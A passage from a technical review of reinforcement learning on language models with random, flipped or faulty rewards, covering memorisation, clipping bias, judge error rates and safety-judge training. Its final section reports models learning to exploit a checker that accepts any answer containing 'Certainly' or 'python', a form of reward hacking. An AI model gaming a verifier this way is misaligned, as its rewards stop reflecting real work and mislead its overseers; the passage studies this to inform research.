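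Their method for identifying memorised questions would also pick up ones that the model solved by switching to code, because they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model's 78 per cent is odd, because it was supposed to have failed these questions. Differences in prompts or sampling may explain this. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4 per cent of the benchmark's questions in Wu and colleagues' test.

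A more selective experiment avoids some of these problems. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise prompts likely to trigger a memorised answer. They weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when the probe fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly answered correctly, but on none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or the 100 from LiveMathBench. Weakening the neurons made 19 of those 128 MATH-500 answers wrong.

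This result is good causal evidence of memorisation for about 15 per cent of the new successes. The rest may depend on stored answers that the intervention failed to disrupt, or on something else. Results on LiveMathBench suggest other causes, because scores rose slightly and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

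### Four algorithms and a two-armed bandit

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the MATH dataset with four algorithms, using random rewards in some runs and correct ones in others. PPO and GRPO use clipping, while RLOO and REBEL do not. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. REBEL takes pairs of answers and adjusts the model's weights until the change in the answers' relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards.

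RLOO and REBEL improved the model when the rewards were correct and left its performance flat when they were random. PPO and GRPO could change performance considerably under random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

Some algebra helps to separate two of the heuristics that Oertell and colleagues blame, clipping and normalisation. GRPO's subtraction of the group mean is the same as RLOO's comparison apart from a constant factor:

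$$r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)$$

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the rewards are coin flips, the standard deviation depends only on the flips, so dividing by it can change the size of updates but cannot favour one kind of answer. Of the heuristics they name, only clipping can push training in a consistent direction. But a consistent push should not raise performance on one seed and lower it on another, so GRPO's mixed results look more like drift.

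The two-armed bandit experiment shows the push more clearly because it involves no language model, so neither memorised questions nor Python can explain the result. A policy chose repeatedly between two options with the same expected payoff, which left nothing to learn. REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method, did not push the policy towards either option. GRPO tended to push it towards whichever option it had favoured at the start. The bias towards existing preferences is therefore real, though the experiment cannot show how much of it remains in a model with billions of weights.

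Two seeds are too few to estimate an average effect of GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, shows how many a study needs. When repeated runs of the same setup have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. These figures match the usual formula for comparing two setups with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level:

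$$n\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per setup, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the gain. If $\sigma$ were 5 points, one run of each setup would be enough to detect a gain of 21.4 points. But random rewards can make $\sigma$ much larger, and if it were 25 points, detecting a 20-point gain would take 25 runs per setup.

### How large is the clipping bias?

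*Exploration vs Exploitation*, which appeared in December 2025, argues that clipping has too little effect to explain the gains. The argument compares two quantities for a sampled answer with advantage $A$. One is the objective without clipping, $N$. The other is the correction $C$ that clipping makes to tokens above the upper limit:

$$N=\sum_{t}\rho_tA,\qquad C=\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)\,A$$

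In the study's runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens, and the average was about 0.1 per cent. For that average, with groups of 16 answers and 4,096 tokens per answer, the researchers proved that the typical size of $N$ is at least 17 times that of $C$. They conclude that clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the bound compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards the unclipped part averages zero, so its large pushes tend to cancel, while a small push in a constant direction accumulates. Suppose each update moves the policy 17 units in a random direction and one unit in a fixed direction. After $n$ updates, the random part has moved the policy about $17\sqrt{n}$ units and the fixed part has moved it $n$ units, so the two are about equal after 17² = 289 updates. Shao and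 colleagues' run had 2,400 updates. In real training the ratio may be well above 17 and clipping does not always push the same way, but a ratio of this size doesn't rule out a cumulative effect.

The study's experiments are harder to dismiss. The researchers repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, with and without clipping. Some runs with clipping got worse, and runs without it often improved. They also did six runs at each of two tighter clipping settings, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Some of these runs failed to improve, while the successful ones ended near 70 per cent on MATH-500 regardless of the clipping range. Without clipping, the policy's entropy rose instead of falling, but scores could still improve.

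This conflicts with Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards gave no reliable gain without clipping. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that the studies ran different experiments.

| Study | Training problems | Learning rate | Notable difference | Result with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | DeepScaleR | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Prompt does not ask for a boxed answer | Reliable gains only with clipping |
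| *Exploration vs Exploitation* | DeepScaleR | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Prompt asks for a boxed answer | Gains in some runs, with or without clipping |
| Oertell and colleagues | MATH | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Answers limited to 1,024 tokens | GRPO up on one seed, down on another; RLOO and REBEL flat |

The prompt may matter most, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score depends so strongly on it. No group has yet varied the prompt and clipping together over enough seeds to settle the disagreement.

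### Do stronger models gain more?

In place of clipping, *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct answers' rewards, measured from the group mean, add up to $n(G-n)/G$. Coin flips divert some of this total to wrong answers. The average loss and its variance are

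$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\text{loss}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 with eight correct answers, the average loss is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct answers, the average falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation to about 0.66. This would explain why accurate models had smoother training curves than models that started near 50 per cent.

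The theory does not explain why a model should improve. On average, random rewards remove the entire advantage of correct answers, however strong the model is. The formula also gives the same loss of advantage whether 2 or 14 of 16 answers are correct. The researchers distinguish these cases by the type of error. In a strong model, more of the loss comes from correct answers that went unrewarded and less from wrong answers that were rewarded. That is a reason to expect less harm, but not to expect a benefit.

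The results on other models matter more because they show that gains are not confined to Qwen2.5-Math. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance collapsed. With clipping, it also improved, without its gradients exploding. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

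The researchers also trained models on harder problems from past AIME competitions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little improvement, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training. QwQ-32B is a poor test of whether the effect extends to other developers' models because it also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team.

The distilled Llama is not a clean control for contamination either. The paper describes the Llama family as uncontaminated, but elsewhere states that both this model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. The experiment therefore shows that a Llama model can improve under random rewards, but not that it did so without memorised answers.

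### Incorrect labels that were correct

Training on supposedly incorrect labels had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 24.1 points, only 5 fewer than training on true labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of those labels were right, including eight in a first sample of 20. Some had been marked incorrect because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checking program failed to recognise the same answer written differently.

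Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then compared the labels with those lists using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge. They removed 16.4 per cent of the labels, which left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of the judge's decisions found no errors, so the judge's true error rate was probably below 3 per cent.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again with only incorrect labels left. It scored 9.0 points lower than the model trained on clean data on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. This supports Shao and colleagues' suggestion that incorrect labels work partly as a format reward.

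The correct labels in the old data probably explain only part of the change in the gap from 5 points to 9. When Zhu and Kang mixed clean and incorrect labels, the average loss across benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10 per cent incorrect labels to 9.8 with 100 per cent. If the loss rises evenly between those figures, making 16.4 per cent of the labels correct would recover about 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times Shao and colleagues', and made one update per batch instead of eight.

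Zhu and Kang report that several modified versions of GRPO, including two with different clipping rules, failed to make up for data with 50 per cent incorrect labels. Those runs are a weak test of clipping, though, because they used only one update per batch.

They found similar damage from ordinary human mistakes. They corrected 372 of the 600 exercises in a set that asks a model to turn questions into database queries. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, including ones from Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected set than on the corrected one.

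None of this affects the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, because those rewards were assigned by coin flip, without using labels. Zhu and Kang separately tested random labels, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score.

### Why random labels did harm

A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn it. A random label is a fixed, arbitrary answer, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, that the model must match to earn a reward.

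Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 12, in 12 of 16 attempts, and four different wrong numbers in the others. The label is 12 with a probability of one in 1,000. In that case the 12 correct answers each have an advantage of +0.58 and the four wrong ones −1.73. But the label is four times as likely to match one of the wrong numbers. The lucky answer then has an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 have −0.26, including all the correct ones. The averages are

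$$\text{correct: }\frac{1(0.58)-4(0.26)}{1000}\approx-0.0005,\qquad \text{wrong: }\frac{-1.73+3.87-3(0.26)}{1000}\approx+0.0014$$

Under coin-flip rewards both averages would be zero, but random labels push the model away from its most frequent answer and towards scattered guesses. If all 16 answers agree, they receive the same reward whatever the label is, so these groups provide no updates to offset this push. This is a plausible reason for the collapse, although Zhu and Kang did not test it directly.

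Labels taken from the model's own mistakes have a different effect, because the model already tends to produce those answers. The model received 149 per cent more reward on these incorrect labels than on clean ones, and its entropy was 9 per cent lower. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop in which training reinforces the model's existing errors.

The damage is easier to see in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Averaged over the benchmarks, the model trained on incorrect labels beat the untrained model only at $k=1$ and fell behind by up to 6.1 points at larger $k$. The model trained on clean data stayed ahead of all the others, by 4.6 to 16.6 points. So incorrect labels made the model's first answer somewhat better but reduced the range of problems it could solve, while correct labels improved both.

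### Fresh arithmetic on OLMo

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can still work when a model has no answers to remember, contrary to what Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggested. They tested released checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2-7B's training on newly generated, school-style arithmetic word problems.

In a checkpoint from the end of pretraining on general text, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by only 4.3. Random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5 per cent, in a slightly later checkpoint that had begun training on higher-quality, more task-focused data. Four of that checkpoint's eight runs reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, and the other four contributed little to the gain. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change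 with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

These gains can't have come from memorised test answers, and the model's accuracy alone doesn't explain them either. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards, 16 times each. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, they gained 4.5 and 0.6 respectively. The gains therefore depended on something about the model being trained, beyond the quality of the answers it was trained on.

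Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and write the answer in a set format, accuracy rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in at least one of the 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. A model can't learn to solve problems from prompts that contain none, so it must already have had the skill. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training may only have taught the model to produce its answers more reliably.

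Their best results come from picking the best of 32 runs by test accuracy. That choice uses information about correct answers, which the rewards did not contain, so the averages are better evidence of what random rewards do by themselves.

### Which explanations survive

The elicitation explanation has held up best. No study found evidence that random rewards taught a model mathematics it could not already do, and the random-token experiment on OLMo is hard to explain otherwise. Researchers still disagree about what training brings out. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B it could be code, memorised answers or a usable answer format, and is probably some of each. Memorisation clearly contributes on MATH-500, but nobody has measured its full contribution, and the OLMo results rule it out as a general explanation.

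The role of clipping is also unresolved. The bandit experiment confirms that GRPO can favour a policy's existing preferences, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports gains without clipping. Model strength, measured by accuracy, predicts the gains poorly across OLMo's checkpoints. Gupta and Joshi also consider the mechanism an open question. They note that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used a Qwen model.

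Later checks most undermined the claim that random or incorrect rewards are nearly as good as correct ones. They came close on MATH-500, but correct rewards did clearly better on new arithmetic problems, and correct labels did clearly better when the model had several attempts at each problem. Similarly, training with a safety judge and training with coin-flip rewards could produce similar refusal rates on a well-known set of harmful prompts but very different rates on prompts the model has never seen.

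## Rewards flipped at a known rate

Coin-flip rewards contain no information about the answers, so any effect they have must come from drift or from the training algorithm itself. A judge that makes occasional random errors is still right most of the time, so its rewards carry a true but weaker signal. Researchers study this case by reversing a reliable checker's verdicts at a rate they choose.

### What the group mean removes

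Let $r^*$ be the reward an answer deserves, 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is harmful, and let $r$ be the reward the judge gives it. Write $a$ for the false-accept rate and $b$ for the false-reject rate. A safe answer earns a reward with probability $1-b$ and a harmful one with probability $a$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=a+(1-a-b)\,r^*=a+J\,r^*$$

The constant $a$ is part of every answer's expected reward, so it is also part of the group's mean. GRPO removes it by subtracting that mean:

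$$\mathbb{E}[r_i-\bar r]=(a+J\,r_i^*)-(a+J\,\bar r^*)=J\,(r_i^*-\bar r^*)$$

Bars mark group means. The result is what a perfect judge would have produced at this step, multiplied by J. Only the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for safe and harmful answers therefore matters, and accepting both more often by the same amount makes no difference.

| Invented judge | False accepts | False rejects | Average reward, safe answer | Average reward, harmful answer | J |
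|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 12% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of everything | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Slightly misleading | 60% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

In a group of eight answers, four of them safe, the judge with 12 per cent false accepts and 5 per cent false rejects gives an expected mean reward of 0.535. Safe answers score 0.415 above that mean on average, and harmful answers 0.415 below it. These differences are 83 per cent of the 0.5 that a perfect judge would give. With the coin flip, safe and harmful answers both average the group mean, so the reward does not favour the safe ones.

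A judge's accuracy doesn't determine its J. If 95 per cent of a policy's answers are safe, a judge that accepts every answer is right 95 per cent of the time, but its J is zero.

### When most answers are alike

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which includes the variation that the judge's mistakes add. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the resulting gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers. If $s$ is the share of answers that are safe, then for large groups

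$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{safe}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{harmful}]=\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=a+Js$$

where $q$ is the share of answers the judge accepts. For the judge with J = 0.83, the formula gives these gaps:

| Safe answers | Gap with a perfect judge | Gap with this judge | Share of the gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.26 | 49% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.66 | 83% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.88 | 63% |

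The judge's J is the same in every row, but its mistakes do more damage when the answers are nearly all safe or nearly all harmful. When 95 per cent of answers are safe, about half of those the judge rejects are in fact safe, and when 99 per cent are safe, this rises to 85 per cent. Once a policy has almost stopped giving harmful answers, the judge therefore helps much less in removing the last of them than we would expect from J.

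### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues used this gap to model training on a single prompt. If $p$ is the probability of a bad answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their model $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. At zero there is only drift, and below zero bad answers take over. The title of the paper refers to this result: as long as J is positive, random errors change the rate of learning but not its final outcome.

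The difference in rate can be large, though. With no false rejects, the remaining share of bad answers eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many steps in total. With any false rejects, it eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so halving it takes twice as many. In a run of fixed length, slower learning looks the same as a worse result.

The model also implies that training can only elicit answers that the policy already gives, by reweighting them. If a policy never produces a good answer to a prompt, $p$ is 1 and the rate of change is zero, however accurate the judge. When several kinds of answer are good, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If a judge gives all safe answers the same reward, safe answers would therefore replace unsafe ones. The policy would end up giving whichever kind of safe answer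 it gave most often before training, which could easily be a stock refusal.

To test the predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program the model wrote against unit tests, which check its output on particular inputs, and then flipped verdicts at random. Training lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, with eight answers per group and no KL penalty. The scores are averages over five seeds, measured with correct verdicts on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of those 594.

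| J | False accepts | False rejects | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results fall in the predicted order. The J = 0 run is also a random-reward experiment. It gained only 0.6 points, so drift did very little for this model on this task. By comparison, coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points.

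The collapse at J = −0.1 fits the theory less well. The formula predicts a weaker push towards bad answers in that run than towards good ones in either run at J = 0.3. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while those runs gained 1.8 and 3.2. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer answers, which scored zero when they hit the length limit even if they would have been right. That would add false rejects and lower J further. The result supports the prediction that accuracy falls when J is below zero, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a slightly misleading judge would do harm.

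### Whether false accepts or false rejects cost more

At J = 0.3, the run with only false accepts gained less than the run with only false rejects. Rad and colleagues connect this to the long-run rates of $1/t$ and $1/t^2$, but those rates favour the run with only false accepts, which gained less.

The standard deviation is a better explanation. When only 12.8 per cent of answers are right, a checker that wrongly accepts 70 per cent of bad programs adds much more variation to the rewards than one that never accepts a bad program. With their error rates, the formula gives a gap of 0.68 for the lenient checker and 1.56 for the strict one. These figures are only a rough guide, because in groups of eight the strict checker would often reject every answer and produce no update.

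When most answers are good, the same calculation gives the opposite result. At 90 per cent good answers, the gap is 1.76 with only false accepts and 0.68 with only false rejects. Random false rejects should therefore slow safety training more on plainly harmful requests that a chat model usually refuses, while random false accepts should slow it more on disguised requests that the model usually answers. None of this applies to false accepts that the policy can learn to trigger.

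### Flipping whole groups or single answers

Two experiments can have the same J and still train the policy differently, depending on how the errors are distributed within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several arrangements of errors on short Python exercises, with 374 for training and 90 for validation. Each group had 16 answers, and the reward was the fraction of three unit tests that a program passed.

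The researchers reversed test results with a probability of 10 per cent, either for all 16 answers to a problem together or for each answer separately. J is 0.8 in both cases. Flipping whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best validation score from 90.0 to 89.1 per cent, while flipping single answers lowered it to 86.4 per cent. Zhipu AI's GLM4 9B scored 90.5 per cent without flips, 90.0 with group flips and 86.6 with single flips. The single-answer results come from only one or two seeds per model, but the pattern is similar in both models.

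Reversing a whole group turns every reward $r$ into $1-r$, which changes the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A+f(-A)=(1-2f)A=J\,A$$

If all 16 verdicts in a group are flipped together at a rate of 10 per cent, nine groups in ten train the model in the right direction and one trains it in exactly the opposite direction. If each verdict is flipped independently at the same rate, the chance that all 16 are right is only $0.9^{16}$, or about 18.5 per cent.

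Groups in which all the answers are equally good probably add to the difference. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing every verdict leaves the rewards identical and produces no update. Reversing a single verdict gives that program an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 an advantage of +0.26, even though all 16 are correct. Such updates average out to zero, but they add drift, and they become more common as the policy improves. A chat model that already refuses most harmful requests would produce many such groups from the start.

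Plesner and colleagues also raised the group flip rate in steps. Qwen3 8B's best score fell by 0.4 points at 20 per cent, 2.1 at 30 per cent, 8.3 at 40 per cent and 30.1 at 50 per cent. At 50 per cent J is zero, but the model still scored 59.9, compared with 48.7 before training. They never flipped the penalty for answers without a code block, so the model still learned from the reward to produce one.

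*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also found that flipping the rewards for whole questions did little damage, though it trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO rather than GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent with rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. With rewards flipped on 50 per cent of questions, the model learned nothing.

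This tolerance of flipped rewards may not carry over to safety. Wrong answers to a mathematics question are usually scattered over many values, so rewarding them doesn't reinforce any one answer. But complying with harmful requests is a single behaviour, and reversing the verdicts on 40 per cent of harmful requests would consistently reward it on those requests. If they shared a topic, the policy could learn to comply on that topic.

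### Why the measured losses disagree

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They trained five small Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems, deciding separately for each answer whether to flip its verdict. Most runs used Dr. GRPO, the variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that drops the divisions by answer length and standard deviation. Final accuracy was 0.2 to 30.7 points lower than in a run without flips, depending on the model and the error rates.

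| Study | Model | What was flipped | J | Score without flips | Score with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Single answers | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Single answers | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Whole groups | 0.2 | 90.0 | 81.7 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Whole questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
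| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Single answers | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Single answers | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Single answers | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |

The results vary partly because the researchers flipped different units. In all the runs that withstood a J of 0.2, they flipped the rewards for whole groups or questions.

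Training length explains another part. Rad and colleagues went through their problems twice and stopped while accuracy was still rising. Their model kept about 73 per cent of the clean gain at J = 0.7 and 23 or 40 per cent at J = 0.3, so the gains were roughly proportional to J. Plesner and colleagues went through their much smaller set about 33 times, long enough for scores to level off. At J = 0.2, Qwen3 8B kept about 80 per cent of the clean gain. This is the pattern to expect if random errors mainly slow learning.

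A KL penalty changes the theory, because it holds the policy near its reference model and lets training settle before bad answers disappear. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, under such a penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which GRPO settles. In their formula, the final odds of a right answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by

$$\exp\Big(\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\Big)$$

The proof doesn't explain their large losses, however. Without the division by $\sigma$, as in Dr. GRPO, the factor becomes $\exp(J/\beta)$. Their $\beta$ was 0.01, so even at J = 0.1 the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that first answered a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts would end up answering it correctly about 96 per cent of the time. The noisy runs probably stopped while their accuracy was still well below the level where it would have settled.

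Their correction for noisy rewards points the same way. It replaces each reward $r$ with $(r-a)/J$, using known or estimated error rates. Once training subtracts the group mean, the constant cancels again:

$$\frac{r_i-a}{J}-\frac{\bar r-a}{J}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{J}$$

In Dr. GRPO, the correction therefore only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty and can make the updates larger. The correction can't identify which verdicts were wrong, but it still raised accuracy in every Dr. GRPO run with flipped verdicts in the main experiments. With 10 per cent false accepts and 20 per cent false rejects, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8 to 71.0 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent for the run without flips. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise. A simpler possibility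 is that the reward was too weak in all the uncorrected runs, including the one without flips. Training on clean rewards with the same multiplier would test this.

The main runs also had no clipping. In a separate 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, standard clipping raised the accuracy of uncorrected noisy runs by 5.7 to 6.8 points, while very tight clipping lowered it. The test had no clean runs for comparison, so clipping may have helped training in general without making it more resistant to errors.

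Differences between model families are harder to interpret. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' study when rewards were flipped on 30 per cent of questions. J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. But Plesner and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B was unstable even without flips, and its score fell from a best of 65.8 to 50.5 by the end of training. The flips may therefore have worsened an existing instability. In El Mansouri and colleagues' study, one Llama model lost the most and another lost the least. Llama-3.2-3B also lost less at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7. Because the study used one fixed seed, this suggests that chance had a large effect.

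Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes harmed training. None of these results conflicts with that finding, because those mistakes favour particular answers rather than being random.

### Flipped labels in safety training

The closest safety experiment uses a different training method from GRPO. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels on 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the training pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with a safer and a less safe response to each prompt. They evaluated the trained models on clean data. One of the training methods was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

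DPO's win rate fell markedly as the flip rate rose, in both models tested, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-mini preferred the model's response on safety. It fell less for DPO variants designed for unreliable labels. Yang and colleagues' method, which trains the model to withstand small changes to safety-related weights, did best. However, its strongest version also used preferences from a separate reward model already trained on PKU-SafeRLHF data, so the swapped labels didn't corrupt that part of its training signal.

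These results can't replace a GRPO experiment. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while GRPO scores new ones that the policy generates as it changes. Swapping a pair also makes both errors at once, rewarding the harmful response and penalising the safe one.

Random errors change the preference that DPO trains a model towards. If 40 per cent of otherwise similar pairs have swapped labels, DPO's loss is lowest when the model prefers the safer response with a probability of 0.6. GRPO without a KL penalty has no such stopping point, and in Rad and colleagues' model it keeps moving towards safe answers as long as J is positive.

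Gupta and Joshi's table of 16 studies that trained models with faulty checkers includes no run with flipped safety verdicts. The table covers only rewards based on a reference, such as an answer key or a set of tests, so it would leave out most studies that use safety judges.

### When a higher J gives a worse result

J is exact for errors that researchers inject at random, but real judges may behave differently. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained on the verdicts of two existing math reward models. They estimated each model's error rates from correct solutions and from copies with some of the numbers changed.

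| Reward model | False accepts | False rejects | J | Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 52.5% | 70.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 64.0% | 72.6% | 76.5% |

*Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems after training without the correction*

The reward model with the higher J gave the worse result in all three comparisons. Estimation error may explain some of this, since J was uncertain by about 0.11 either way. The altered solutions may also have been easier or harder to judge than the mistakes the policies made.

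A safety team that measured its judge on a standard benchmark would have the same problem. The team would need the judge's verdicts on its own policy's answers. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, estimating a J of 0.83 to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1,270 safe and 1,270 harmful answers with trusted labels. The team would also have to repeat the measurement as the policy changed.

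Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 87.1 per cent, close to the 90.0 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 per cent early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the judge's scores for its programs kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted failing programs more often. Random false accepts alone would not explain why its scores rose as the programs got worse.

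## Errors that follow a pattern, and the patterns of safety judges

The experiments with flipped rewards did not test patterned errors, which a policy can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues compared random and patterned errors by adding each kind to an arithmetic checker that was otherwise always right.

### One word in an arithmetic checker

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled four answers per problem. In some runs the checker erred at random. In others it accepted every answer that contained a chosen word, or every answer close enough to the right value.

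| Checker's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
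| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

*Accuracy on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 per cent.*

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting wrong answers that contained "python" lowered it by 85. The pattern was the same in repeat runs with three seeds, with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and with two other variants of GRPO.

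When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and then worked through the problem much as before. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, rewards within a group no longer differed, so training stalled. Qwen still had the skill, solving 90.0 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts, close to the 91.0 per cent it reached with a perfect checker.

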